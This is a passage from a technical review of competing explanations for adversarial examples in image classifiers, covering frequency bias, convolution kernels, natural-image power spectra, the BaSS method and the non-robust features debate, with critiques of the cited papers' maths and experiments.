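Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last column is only weak evidence against the idea that high frequencies carry useful information, because these networks had never seen low frequencies, which make up most of a complete image. They might have failed even if they had learned something useful. Yin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by applying the same filter in training and testing. On ImageNet, their networks reached about 50% accuracy using only fine detail that is nearly invisible to people. Networks given only low frequencies still exceeded 30% when the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour. Together, the experiments suggest that high frequencies do contain information about the label, but that a network which has learned only from them can't apply it to ordinary images.

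Wang and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency part is just noise. They split the images again using singular value decomposition, a common denoising method that separates an image's dominant patterns from its weaker ones. They found far fewer images than with the frequency split in which the network relied on the weak part and misclassified the dominant one. They take this as a sign that the network uses more than noise, though the evidence is indirect because the two methods discard different parts of the image.

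The order in which a network learns fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis better. During training, they tested a ResNet-18 on low-frequency versions of its training images. After one pass through the data, it already classified about 40% of them correctly at r = 4, which leaves very little detail. High frequencies contributed more later, as training accuracy rose further.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same network on randomly shuffled labels. It needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a comparable training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that worked on the r = 4 images. Shuffling destroys any connection between an object's broad shape and its label, so the network can only memorise individual images, and fine detail is as useful for that as anything else. They therefore attribute the usual order to the data. In their account, the people who assign the labels rely on low frequencies,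 so using those frequencies reduces the loss fastest at the start. They acknowledge another explanation, that networks tend to learn simpler functions first. The shuffled labels don't rule it out, since shuffling also removes any simple function that would fit the data.

If using fine detail makes a network vulnerable, reducing its response to fine detail should help. Wang and colleagues tried this without retraining, by adding to each weight in the network's first-layer filters a multiple ρ of its neighbours' weights:

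$$w_{i,j} \leftarrow w_{i,j} + \rho \sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal{N}(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

This smooths the filters, which weakens their response to high frequencies. With ρ = 1, accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.03 (about 8/255) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, a small gain for such a large intervention, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. The drop in clean accuracy is expected if fine detail is useful, although abruptly changing the first layer of a trained network would probably do some damage anyway.

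### Small filters and the uncertainty principle

The second explanation begins with convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. If the input is a single wave, so is the output, because shifting a wave changes only where its peaks fall. A kernel w therefore just multiplies the wave of frequency k by a number, its gain $\hat w[k]$. If a network consists only of such layers, with no nonlinear steps between them, its gains multiply:

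$$\hat\beta[k] = \hat w_1[k]\;\hat w_2[k]\cdots\hat w_L[k]$$

Here β is the single kernel that has the same effect as all L layers together. Tsuzuku and Sato used this property to prove that the input direction such a network is most sensitive to is a single wave. If the network also shrinks the image between layers, the direction can be a mixture of a few waves. This explains why waves are a natural way to describe a convolutional network's weaknesses, but it doesn't show which waves have the largest gains.

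*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that small kernels favour high frequencies. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and implicit bias is the tendency of its architecture to affect which of these training finds. The paper builds on a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues about linear networks. According to the theorem, if every kernel is as wide as the image, training favours solutions that use few frequencies, and more strongly so with more layers. Under the theorem, these frequencies could be high or low. In fully connected networks, where every unit has a separate weight for every input, training favours small weights instead, with no preference for particular frequencies.

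Ortega Caro and colleagues derive the preference for high frequencies from the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a pattern confined to a small space can't also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. For example, a wave can complete 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cycles along a row of eight pixels whose ends join up. If 0 and 1 cycles count as low frequencies and the rest as high, a kernel that covers all eight pixels with equal weights has no energy at high frequencies, because it responds only to the row's average. A kernel that covers just one pixel has 62.5% of its energy at high frequencies, because it passes every wave equally.

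A kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels lies between these extremes. Its gain for a wave of k cycles is

$$\hat w[k] = \frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi k/8)}{3}$$

The gain is 1 for the flat part, about 0.80 for one cycle, 0.33 for two, −0.14 for three and −0.33 for four. About 14% of the kernel's energy is at high frequencies, and no choice of the three weights can bring that share below about 13%. If a network has only three-pixel kernels, each of them must let some high frequencies through.

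However, a three-pixel kernel can't confine its energy to the highest frequencies either, because a narrow kernel must spread its energy over many frequencies. Compared with the spectrum of a full-width kernel or a photograph, this spread looks like a bias toward high frequencies. It is more consistent with the even spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured than with one concentrated at high frequencies.

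The argument is less secure for a whole network than for one kernel. The proof in the 2020 paper relies on an inequality under which the proportion of energy at low frequencies after several layers can't exceed the product of the proportions for the individual layers. The averaging kernel is a counterexample. One layer with this kernel has 86% of its energy at low frequencies, so by the inequality two layers should have at most 74%, but they have 98%. Stacking smooth kernels makes the overall response smoother, because together they cover more pixels. The uncertainty principle limits each layer, but the claim about whole networks has to rest on experiments.

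In the most direct experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues varied the kernel size in linear networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, from 3 × 3 up to 32 × 32, the full size of the image. Networks with smaller kernels had a larger proportion of high-frequency energy in their overall weights β. The effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one. Stacking kernels that merely average would produce the opposite result, so training evidently doesn't choose such kernels. In a later version of the work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) report that the perturbations follow the same trend.

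The bias toward high frequencies depends on sharing weights across positions as well as on small kernels. A locally connected network also processes small patches, but it learns separate weights for each position instead of sliding one kernel across the image. These networks had less energy at high frequencies than convolutional networks with kernels of the same size.

In another test, Caro and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 class its own faint pattern, confined to a band of low, middle or high frequencies, and added it to the training and test images. Without the patterns, linear networks with three hidden layers classified about 40% to 43% of images correctly. With low-frequency patterns, all of them reached 100%. With high-frequency patterns, the network with small kernels reached 98.5%, the locally connected one 54.7%, and the one with full-width kernels only 41.0%. Every network was trained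 with the same patterns, so the architecture must have determined which of them could learn the patterns easily.

### Separating the data from the architecture

Researchers can test the two explanations by varying the training images and the architecture separately. If useful fine detail in the images is the main cause, accurate networks trained on the same images should have perturbations with similar spectra, whatever their architectures. Changing the images so that fine detail no longer predicts the label should change the spectrum. If small shared kernels are the main cause, the spectrum should vary with the architecture even when the images stay the same.

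The two explanations also differ on transfer. If the data explanation is right, a perturbation should work against any network that has learned the same useful detail, whereas if the architectural one is right, it should work best between networks with similar kernels. Szegedy and colleagues' split-data experiment doesn't show which is right, because its two networks had the same design and their training images came from the same collection.

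Most of the evidence from experiments that change a network's architecture supports the idea that architecture affects the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and, in most layers, relate the patches to one another instead of sliding small kernels over the image. They stopped the ResNet's training early so that all the networks were about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. The perturbations against the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet. A transformer's first layer still applies the same weights to every patch, which amounts to a convolution. Giving each patch its own weights in that layer shifted the perturbations to even lower frequencies.

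Caro and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on ImageNet. Perturbations were highest in frequency for purely convolutional networks, lower for transformers, and in between for hybrids of the two. In filtering experiments, Chen and colleagues also found that much of a perturbation's effectiveness against transformers came from its low and middle frequencies. These differences are hard to explain by the data alone.

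The frequency of perturbations also depends on the data. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, which contain little useful fine detail, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no comparable difference between architectures, so they limit their hypothesis to data sets where high frequencies help with the task. Perturbations also change during training, even when the architecture and images stay the same. When the same group attacked a ResNet-18 at successive stages of training, the early perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, and later ones were smaller and had more high-frequency energy. This matches the order of learning that Wang and colleagues observed. On this account, the images determine what fine detail there is to learn, and the architecture affects how readily a network learns it.

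Neither explanation, however, shows that reliance on high frequencies is what makes a network vulnerable. Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex. The more robust networks had less perturbation energy in a band of high frequencies (rank correlation −0.81). To test whether the shift in frequency caused the robustness, they trained other networks on a mixture of normal images and images with only a chosen frequency band intact. Steering networks towards low frequencies shifted the perturbations much more than matching brain activity had, but made the networks only modestly more robust.

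Attacks by Ortega Caro and colleagues support the same conclusion. They ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 against 18 networks, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks with small and full-width kernels, and transformers. The perturbations had very different spectra, but the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on every network.

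## The view that a long-tailed image spectrum explains the vulnerability

Many of the networks that Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked were trained on photographs, regardless of architecture. Photographs have most of their energy at a few low frequencies, and another explanation of adversarial examples starts from this imbalance. It connects the two earlier views, because a small change at a frequency with little energy makes an image improbable.

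### The power law

Averaged over many photographs, the power S at spatial frequency f falls roughly as a power of the frequency:

$$S(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2$$

*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) dates the first reports of this law to 1987 and gives a later explanation, in which photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured the spectrum in random 128 × 128 pixel patches and found an exponent close to 2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. The law goes together with scale invariance, which *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) describes: enlarging or shrinking natural images leaves their average spectrum the same.

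With an exponent of exactly 2, every doubling of frequency contains the same amount of energy, because it covers four times as many waves as the doubling below it and each wave has a quarter of the power. This gives the spectrum a long tail of many waves with little power each. If frequencies run from 1 to 16, as they roughly do in a CIFAR-10 image, the waves between 8 and 16 make up about three-quarters of the total and share a quarter of the energy. The waves between 1 and 2 make up about 1% of the total and have another quarter.

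### From faint to improbable

A simple model shows why a change at a faint frequency lowers an image's probability so much. Subtract the average image, apply the cosine transform, and treat each coefficient $\hat x(f)$ as an independent Gaussian variable with variance S(f). The log density of an image is then

$$\log p(x) = \text{const} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_f \frac{|\hat x(f)|^2}{S(f)}$$

Adding a perturbation δ replaces $\hat x(f)$ with $\hat x(f) + \hat\delta(f)$. Squaring this sum gives the old term, a term in $|\hat\delta(f)|^2$, and a cross term that contains both. If δ is fixed in advance, the cross term averages to zero over images, so the expected drop in log density is

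$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x) - \log p(x+\delta)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_f \frac{|\hat\delta(f)|^2}{S(f)}$$

If S(f) is proportional to 1/f², a step of a given size lowers the log density 256 times as much at frequency 16 as at frequency 1, on average. Suppose coefficients typically vary by 16 units at frequency 1 and by 1 unit at frequency 16. A step of 2 units at frequency 1 lowers the log density by 0.008 on average, so the density falls by less than 1%. The same step at frequency 16 lowers the log density by 2 on average, so the density falls by a factor of about 7. If a perturbation has equal energy in every wave, about 94% of the total drop in log density comes from waves with frequencies between 8 and 16.

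This is only an illustration, though its main assumption has some support. According to *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026), if shifting the images in a collection doesn't change its statistics, the distribution of each Fourier coefficient approaches a Gaussian as the images get larger, whose variance is the expected power at that frequency. In real data sets, the histograms of most coefficients are close to Gaussian.

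But an image can be non-Gaussian even if each of its coefficients looks Gaussian on its own. A sharp edge needs many waves whose peaks line up, and in the Gaussian model they would line up only by chance. *Pattern theory* observes that samples from the scale-invariant Gaussian model look like clouds. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes the fat tails of real image statistics, where extreme values occur more often than in a Gaussian. It also recounts an experiment in which Ruderman turned greyscale photographs into pure black and white. The power law survived this obvious change, and the small correction to its exponent of 2 moved only from 0.19 to 0.20.

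The model also predicts the same expected drop for an adversarial perturbation as for random noise with the same spectrum, because that drop depends only on how much energy δ has at each frequency.

An attacker also chooses δ after seeing the image, so the cross term needn't average to zero. A perturbation that cancels some of the fine detail can even raise the density. For example, if a coefficient at frequency 16 is +1, a purely high-frequency step of −1 makes the image about 65% more probable under the model. High frequency and low probability therefore go together for changes chosen independently of the image, but not necessarily for attacks.

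Ordinary classifiers don't seem to learn anything like the power law. Salvatore and colleagues generated images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class. For ordinary classifiers, these images had a flat spectrum. For more robust ones, the spectrum fell more steeply with frequency, but less steeply than in natural images.

### Faint frequencies are slow to learn and easy to overwrite

The power S(f) also affects how fast a network learns. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, analyse a linear model that receives an image's cosine coefficients as inputs. The correct output is a weighted sum of these coefficients, and the model has to find the weights. If the inputs are Gaussian, as in the model above, gradient descent with learning rate η shrinks the error in the weight for frequency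 f at the rate

$$e_f(t) = \big(1 - \eta\, S(f)\big)^t\, e_f(0)$$

If the error at frequency 1 halves at each step, then under the 1/f² law the error at frequency 16 takes about 355 steps to halve. The same equation describes the leftover weights discussed earlier, because the weight never changes where S(f) is zero.

The training loss barely registers these errors either. An error of a given size in the weight at frequency 16 adds 256 times less to the expected loss than the same error at frequency 1. The attacker, by contrast, doesn't care how much power natural images have. For a model that fits the data perfectly, Ma and colleagues show that the expected loss under the worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε is

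$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

A weight at a frequency that is faint in the images helps an attacker as much as an equally large weight at a strong frequency, but training constrains it much less. This seems the best argument for a link between the spectrum and vulnerability, and it doesn't depend on a density model or on the claim that perturbed images are improbable.

Ma and colleagues also tested real networks by removing more than half of the cosine waves from the training images, either those with the least energy or those with the highest frequencies. Accuracy on unaltered test images remained high. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that fine detail predicts the label, because a network can do without detail that duplicates information in coarser shapes. Ma and colleagues call such frequencies irrelevant and argue that training does not fully constrain how a network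 uses them.

They then divided the waves into ten bands of equal size and added Gaussian noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by about the same amount for all networks. As the frequency rose, the noise soon stopped affecting networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, but networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the networks trained with Adam or RMSProp were highly vulnerable to noise in bands 5 to 7. The images and the architecture stayed the same, so the spectrum of the data alone can't determine the vulnerability. The spectrum allows fragile solutions, and the training method affects which solution a network reaches.

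Faintness can also matter without any failure of learning. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares the energy of the image with that of the perturbation at each frequency:

$$\text{SNR}(f) = \frac{\text{energy of the image at } f}{\text{energy of the perturbation at } f}$$

If the perturbation's power spectrum is flat and the image's follows the 1/f² law, the ratio of image power to perturbation power is 256 times lower at frequency 16 than at frequency 1. A small perturbation can then overwrite a faint high-frequency feature, however well the network has learned it.

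These two mechanisms suggest different remedies. If networks are vulnerable because they have learned faint frequencies badly, teaching them those frequencies better should make them more robust. But if they are vulnerable because faint clues are easy to overwrite, learning to rely on those clues more should make them less robust.

### The under-fitting argument

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Visual Model Robustness*, take the first position. They treat the spectrum of a single image as a long-tailed data set in which frequency bands take the place of classes. For each ring of frequencies at radius $r_i$ from the centre of the spectrum, they measure the power $AI(r_i)$ and its share of the total:

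$$\pi_i = \frac{AI(r_i)}{\sum_k AI(r_k)}$$

The innermost bands that together hold 80% of the power form the low-frequency part of the image, or the head, and the remaining bands form the high-frequency part, or the tail. Lin and colleagues base this split on the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes. They report that the boundary falls at about 20% of the maximum radius on data sets with different image sizes, which makes it less arbitrary than a radius chosen by hand.

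They fitted the shares with a curve of the form $\pi = C r^{-\alpha}$ and found an exponent of 1.441 for CIFAR-10, 1.157 for Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel pictures) and 1.184 for ImageNet. These are well below the usual 2. Part of the gap may come from the method of counting. Adding up the power around each ring instead of averaging it would lower an exponent of 2 to 1, and so would using the strength of each wave instead of its square.

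This definition makes most frequencies "high". On a 32 × 32 grid, at most about 7% of positions lie inside the boundary, so a perturbation with a flat spectrum has at least 93% of its energy in the tail. Maiya and colleagues instead count the whole lower half of their cosine frequencies as low. Some disagreements about whether networks are sensitive to high frequencies may therefore come from different definitions of "high".

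To show that networks under-fit the tail, Lin and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and split the test images into low- and high-frequency parts. They moved the weights away from their trained values along two directions and plotted the loss on each part. The trained network was in a flat region close to a minimum for the low-frequency parts, but on a steep slope for the high-frequency parts, with a better minimum some distance away. They conclude that learning had converged for low frequencies but not for high ones.

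The plots could also be explained by the network's training on complete images, which never required it to minimise its loss on high-frequency parts alone. Its weights would probably be on a slope of the loss, not at a minimum, for any kind of input it hadn't seen in training, even if it had extracted all the useful fine detail from complete images. The loss values also suggest this explanation. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.30, but the lowest labelled contour in the high-frequency plot is at 2.7, so even the better minimum may be worse than uninformed guessing.

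The next step of the argument is from under-fitting to sensitivity, but under-fitting makes a model oversensitive only when its incompletely trained weights are too large, as leftover starting weights can be. The slope in the plots describes how the loss changes with the weights, whereas an attacker changes the image, and the loss can be steep in one and flat in the other. In the linear model, suppose the correct weight at some frequency is 1 and training has raised it only from 0 to 0.1. The model under-fits that frequency, and because the weight is so small, it hardly reacts to a perturbation there.

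Lin and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity to the image directly, by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and computing its component along each Fourier wave. They then ranked the waves in each image by the size of that component. The largest components were mostly in the tail on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, although ImageNet also had some large ones at low frequencies, and Maiya and colleagues reached a conflicting result on ImageNet. But if gradients were equally large at every frequency, the top-ranked wave would still fall in the tail more than nine times out of ten, because nearly all the waves are there.

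Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in vision transformers and took it as evidence that the vulnerability comes from the images rather than the architecture. But for transformers, they computed the gradient's spectrum separately within each patch. The lowest nonzero frequency in a 16-pixel patch corresponds to 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, so the analysis groups together almost all frequencies below that. It is therefore weak evidence against the experiments in which transformers were more vulnerable than convolutional networks at low frequencies.

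The most direct evidence against the under-fitting argument comes from the order of learning. Ortega Caro and colleagues found that networks became more sensitive to fine detail as they learned it. If under-fitting caused the sensitivity, adversarial perturbations should instead be smallest and most high-frequency early in training, because networks learn low frequencies first.

### Energy and information

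Lin and colleagues explain the under-fitting by saying that high frequencies contain little information. They measure this with spectral entropy, which for band k is

$$H_k = -\pi_k \log \pi_k$$

Their first theorem assumes that the shares follow a power law, $\pi_k = A k^{-\alpha}$, and substitutes this into the definition:

$$H_k = A k^{-\alpha}\big(\alpha \log k - \log A\big)$$

This expression goes to zero as k grows, so high bands have less spectral entropy than low ones. The result adds nothing to the power law it assumes, because $H_k$ depends only on $\pi_k$. As k goes to zero, log k goes to minus infinity and so does the whole expression, not to plus infinity as the theorem states. Neither limit at zero would mean much, since a power law assigns shares greater than 1 to small enough values of k.

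Spectral entropy isn't a consistent measure of energy, because it rises with a band's share of the total only up to about 37% and then falls. With natural logarithms, a band with 90% of the energy scores 0.09, while a band with 10% scores 0.23. The shares in the fitted CIFAR-10 curve are all below 37%, so ranking those bands by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by energy, but that wouldn't be true for every image.

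The larger problem is that none of these quantities involves the label. An image's average brightness can hold most of its energy but be almost useless for telling whether it shows a cat or a dog. By contrast, the faint patterns that Caro and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 had little energy but identified the class perfectly. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group as *Revisiting Visual Model Robustness*, came closer to addressing the role of the label. It proposed that a network starts to rely on high frequencies when the low frequencies no longer agree with the class, and tested this by mixing the low frequencies of some images with the high frequencies of others.

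The second theorem in the 2023 paper is the textbook result that the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over a fixed range. Lin and colleagues infer that a balanced spectrum would help a network learn. But white noise has the flattest spectrum and contains no information about any label. Processing an image also cannot add information about its class.

Balancing the spectrum could still help because, as in the linear model, raising the power at high frequencies speeds up learning there, even though it adds no information. This argument doesn't need spectral entropy. Experiments are needed to test whether learning fine detail faster improves robustness.

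### Evening out the spectrum

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, Balance Spectrum Sampling or BaSS, imitates methods for long-tailed classes that show a network rare classes more often. It gives each of the B bands a new target share based on the logarithm of its power:

$$\hat\pi_i = \frac{\log_\tau AI(r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log_\tau AI(r_j)}$$

Taking logarithms reduces large differences in power between frequency bands. If three bands have powers of 1,000, 100 and 10, their original shares are about 90%, 9% and 1%, and logarithms change the target shares to 50%, 33% and 17%. Lin and colleagues prefer this to a completely flat spectrum, which would also amplify the noise at the highest frequencies.

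They set the base τ to Euler's number e and suggest that future work adapt it to the image size. Changing the base would have no effect, because it divides every logarithm by the same number, which cancels in the fraction. The scale of the pixel values does affect the shares. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies every power by 65,025, which adds about 11 to every natural logarithm and changes the target shares in the example to 38%, 33% and 28%.

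The algorithm printed in the supplement raises another problem. It multiplies the Fourier coefficients in band i by $\pi_i/\hat\pi_i$. For the three bands above, this enlarges the strongest band and nearly erases the weakest:

| Power of the band | Original share | Target share | Printed multiplier | Multiplier that would reach the target |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 90.1% | 50.0% | 1.80 | 0.75 |
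| 100 | 9.0% | 33.3% | 0.27 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 16.7% | 0.05 | 4.30 |

The ratio between the strongest and the weakest band would rise from 100 to about 111,000. Inverting the fraction wouldn't give the target shares either. Power is the square of a coefficient, so the inverted multipliers would overshoot and make the weakest band the strongest. The right multiplier is the square root of $\hat\pi_i/\pi_i$. Lin and colleagues report that the processed images have sharper contours and textures and a flatter power curve, so the printed formula is probably a misprint, but it's unclear from the paper which multipliers the experiments used.

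### What the processed images change

Lin and colleagues first used BaSS in training without adversarial examples. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, on a version processed with BaSS (CIFAR10-B), and on mixtures of the two, then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Perturbation budget | Trained and tested on ordinary images | Trained with 75% processed images, tested on ordinary ones | Trained on processed images, tested on ordinary ones | Trained and tested on processed images |
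|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.63 | 94.88 | 50.12 | 94.13 |
| 1/255 | 42.64 | 56.17 | 25.31 | 75.78 |
| 2/255 | 9.48 | 19.91 | 10.02 | 47.39 |
| 4/255 | 0.53 | 2.48 | 1.45 | 12.02 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The mixture is the fairest test because the test images are the usual ones. It raises accuracy by about 13.5 percentage points at an attack budget of 1/255 and lowers it by less than one point without an attack. At the standard budget of 8/255, it makes almost no difference. Processing only a quarter of the images also raises average accuracy on four kinds of random noise from 55% to 73%.

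These gains don't show that the network learned more from fine detail. The mixture contains images with ordinary and amplified detail under the same labels, so a network that fits both has to tolerate changes in the strength of that detail, which it could do by depending on the detail less. Lin and colleagues point to loss plots in which the mixed training brings the network closer to a minimum for high frequencies, but the lowest labelled contour in those plots is at 2.8, no better than the 2.7 before.

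The last column shows a much larger gain, but the test images have changed as well. If processing amplifies the fine detail in an image, a perturbation of fixed size becomes weaker relative to that detail. Consistent with this, accuracy on processed images at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 is 47%, 12% and 0.5%, close to the 43%, 9% and 0.5% that the ordinary network reaches on ordinary images at half those budgets. Much of the apparent gain in robustness could therefore be a change of scale.

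This matters for the headline results, which combine BaSS with adversarial training. One of the training methods was TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under perturbation. Adding BaSS to TRADES on CIFAR-10 with WRN-34, a large network, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 53.77% to 62.69%, and clean accuracy from 85.66% to 91.20%. With other networks and training methods, the gains under AutoAttack were 7 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 to 6 on CIFAR-100. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, adding BaSS to the method of Mądry and colleagues raised accuracy from 33.37% to 41.77%. Repeated runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 varied by only a few tenths of a point, so chance can't explain the improvement.

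Lin and colleagues say they replaced the original data set with CIFAR10-B for adversarial training, but they describe the test data only as "clean test data", which could mean either version. A network trained normally on only processed images got 50.12% of ordinary test images right. It would be strange if adversarial training on the same kind of images raised that to 91.20%, 5.5 points more than a network trained on ordinary images got. The high figure suggests that they processed the test images too, but adversarial training changes which frequencies a network uses and might narrow the accuracy gap between the two kinds of image.

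If Lin and colleagues did process the test images, BaSS is part of the defence, and the result depends on whether the attacker perturbs the image before or after processing. If the attacker perturbs it afterwards, BaSS has amplified the image's detail but the perturbation budget is unchanged, so the 62.69% isn't comparable with the 53.77% or with the published defences they claim to beat. If the attacker perturbs the original image, BaSS would also amplify the high-frequency part of the perturbation. That attack would also need gradients that pass through the processing, as the failure of PixelDefend showed.

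No other group appears to have published a replication. Running AutoAttack on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with the perturbation added before any processing, would show how much of the gain remains.

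## The view that perturbations follow whatever features the network uses

A network could also be easy to fool because of patterns it has learned well, whereas the under-fitting argument attributes sensitivity to faint detail to poor learning. The network uses any pattern that helps to predict the label, including some that an attacker can easily overwrite. On this view, perturbations aren't tied to any particular frequency and needn't make an image improbable. They alter whichever features the network uses, so their spectrum should change when those features change.

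### Features that are useful but fragile

The best-known version of this view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

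$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation that an attacker can choose for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature.

An example with two Gaussian classes, a case that Ilyas and colleagues also analyse, shows how such features make an accurate classifier fragile. Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each measurement alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the best combination of the two does so 92% of the time. That combination weights each measurement by its class average divided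 by its variance, which gives

$$s = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

A typical member of the positive class, at (1, 0.1), has a score of 2. Lowering the second measurement by 0.2 brings the score to 0. If the classifier used only the first measurement, bringing the score to 0 would take a change of 1, but the classifier would be eight percentage points less accurate.

Nothing in this example is under-fitted, and both measurements vary in the data. The altered point has about a quarter of the density of the original, so it isn't especially improbable either. The second measurement resembles a faint frequency that helps predict the class. The best classifier gives it a large weight because its variance is small, which makes even small differences informative.

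### Learning from wrong labels

If perturbations contain real features, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They took an ordinarily trained classifier C and chose a target class t for each training image x. They then searched within a small budget for the altered image that C most confidently assigns to t:

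$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L_C(x', t)$$

They added the altered image to the new training set with the label t. A picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pairs in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets in two ways. In one set, each image got a random target, so its visible content was unrelated to its new label. In the other, a fixed rule assigned a target to each original class, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The table gives accuracy on clean test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with broader classes.

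| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative, even though its accuracies are lower. A network that had learned from the visible content of the fixed-target set would call every dog a cat and get almost every test image wrong. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps it classify ordinary photographs.

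This result is hard to explain with a boundary that merely leans in a direction in which natural images don't vary. Perturbations against such a boundary would move images along that direction, and a new network could learn to predict the labels from that movement. But clean test images don't vary in that direction, so the network would have to rely on their visible content, which it had learned to associate with the wrong classes. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar argument against the suggestion that non-robust features might just be robust features mixed with useless, fragile ones.

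In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they recorded the last-layer activations of an adversarially trained network, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until it produced matching activations. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had good accuracy on clean images and was substantially robust. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

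The same training method can therefore produce a robust or a fragile network, depending on the data. But the experiment used an adversarially trained network to make the robust images, so it doesn't show that they can be made without one.

On the feature view, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar images learn many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set. This fits the explanation, but five architectures are a small sample, and similarity to a ResNet-50 could account for both results.

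### What the relabelling experiment leaves out

Small perturbations can also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. That is too little to give a dog the feature value of a cat. But if each image's target class is chosen at random and becomes its new label, the shifts create a slight correlation between the feature and the new labels, which a network can learn from thousands of images.

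Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this leakage could matter. He trained a new linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. With the random-target set, it got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 63.3% for the full network. With the fixed-target set, it got only 6.81% right, so leakage doesn't seem to explain that result. Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because features from a deep robust network might leak more.

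Another objection, from Eric Wallace, is that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying weights, since the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. They add that if it is copying features, that is what they hypothesized, because copied features would help on clean images only if they were useful there.

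The most important limit on the feature view comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain almost nothing another network can learn from. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target of the attack and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack looks for a perturbation that makes the target network f predict the chosen class t, while the other ten networks $f_i$ still predict the true class y:

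$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10, using the next class in the list as the target. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave clean test images their true label or the shifted label.

| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a newly trained network | True label after relabelled training | Shifted label after relabelled training |
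|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
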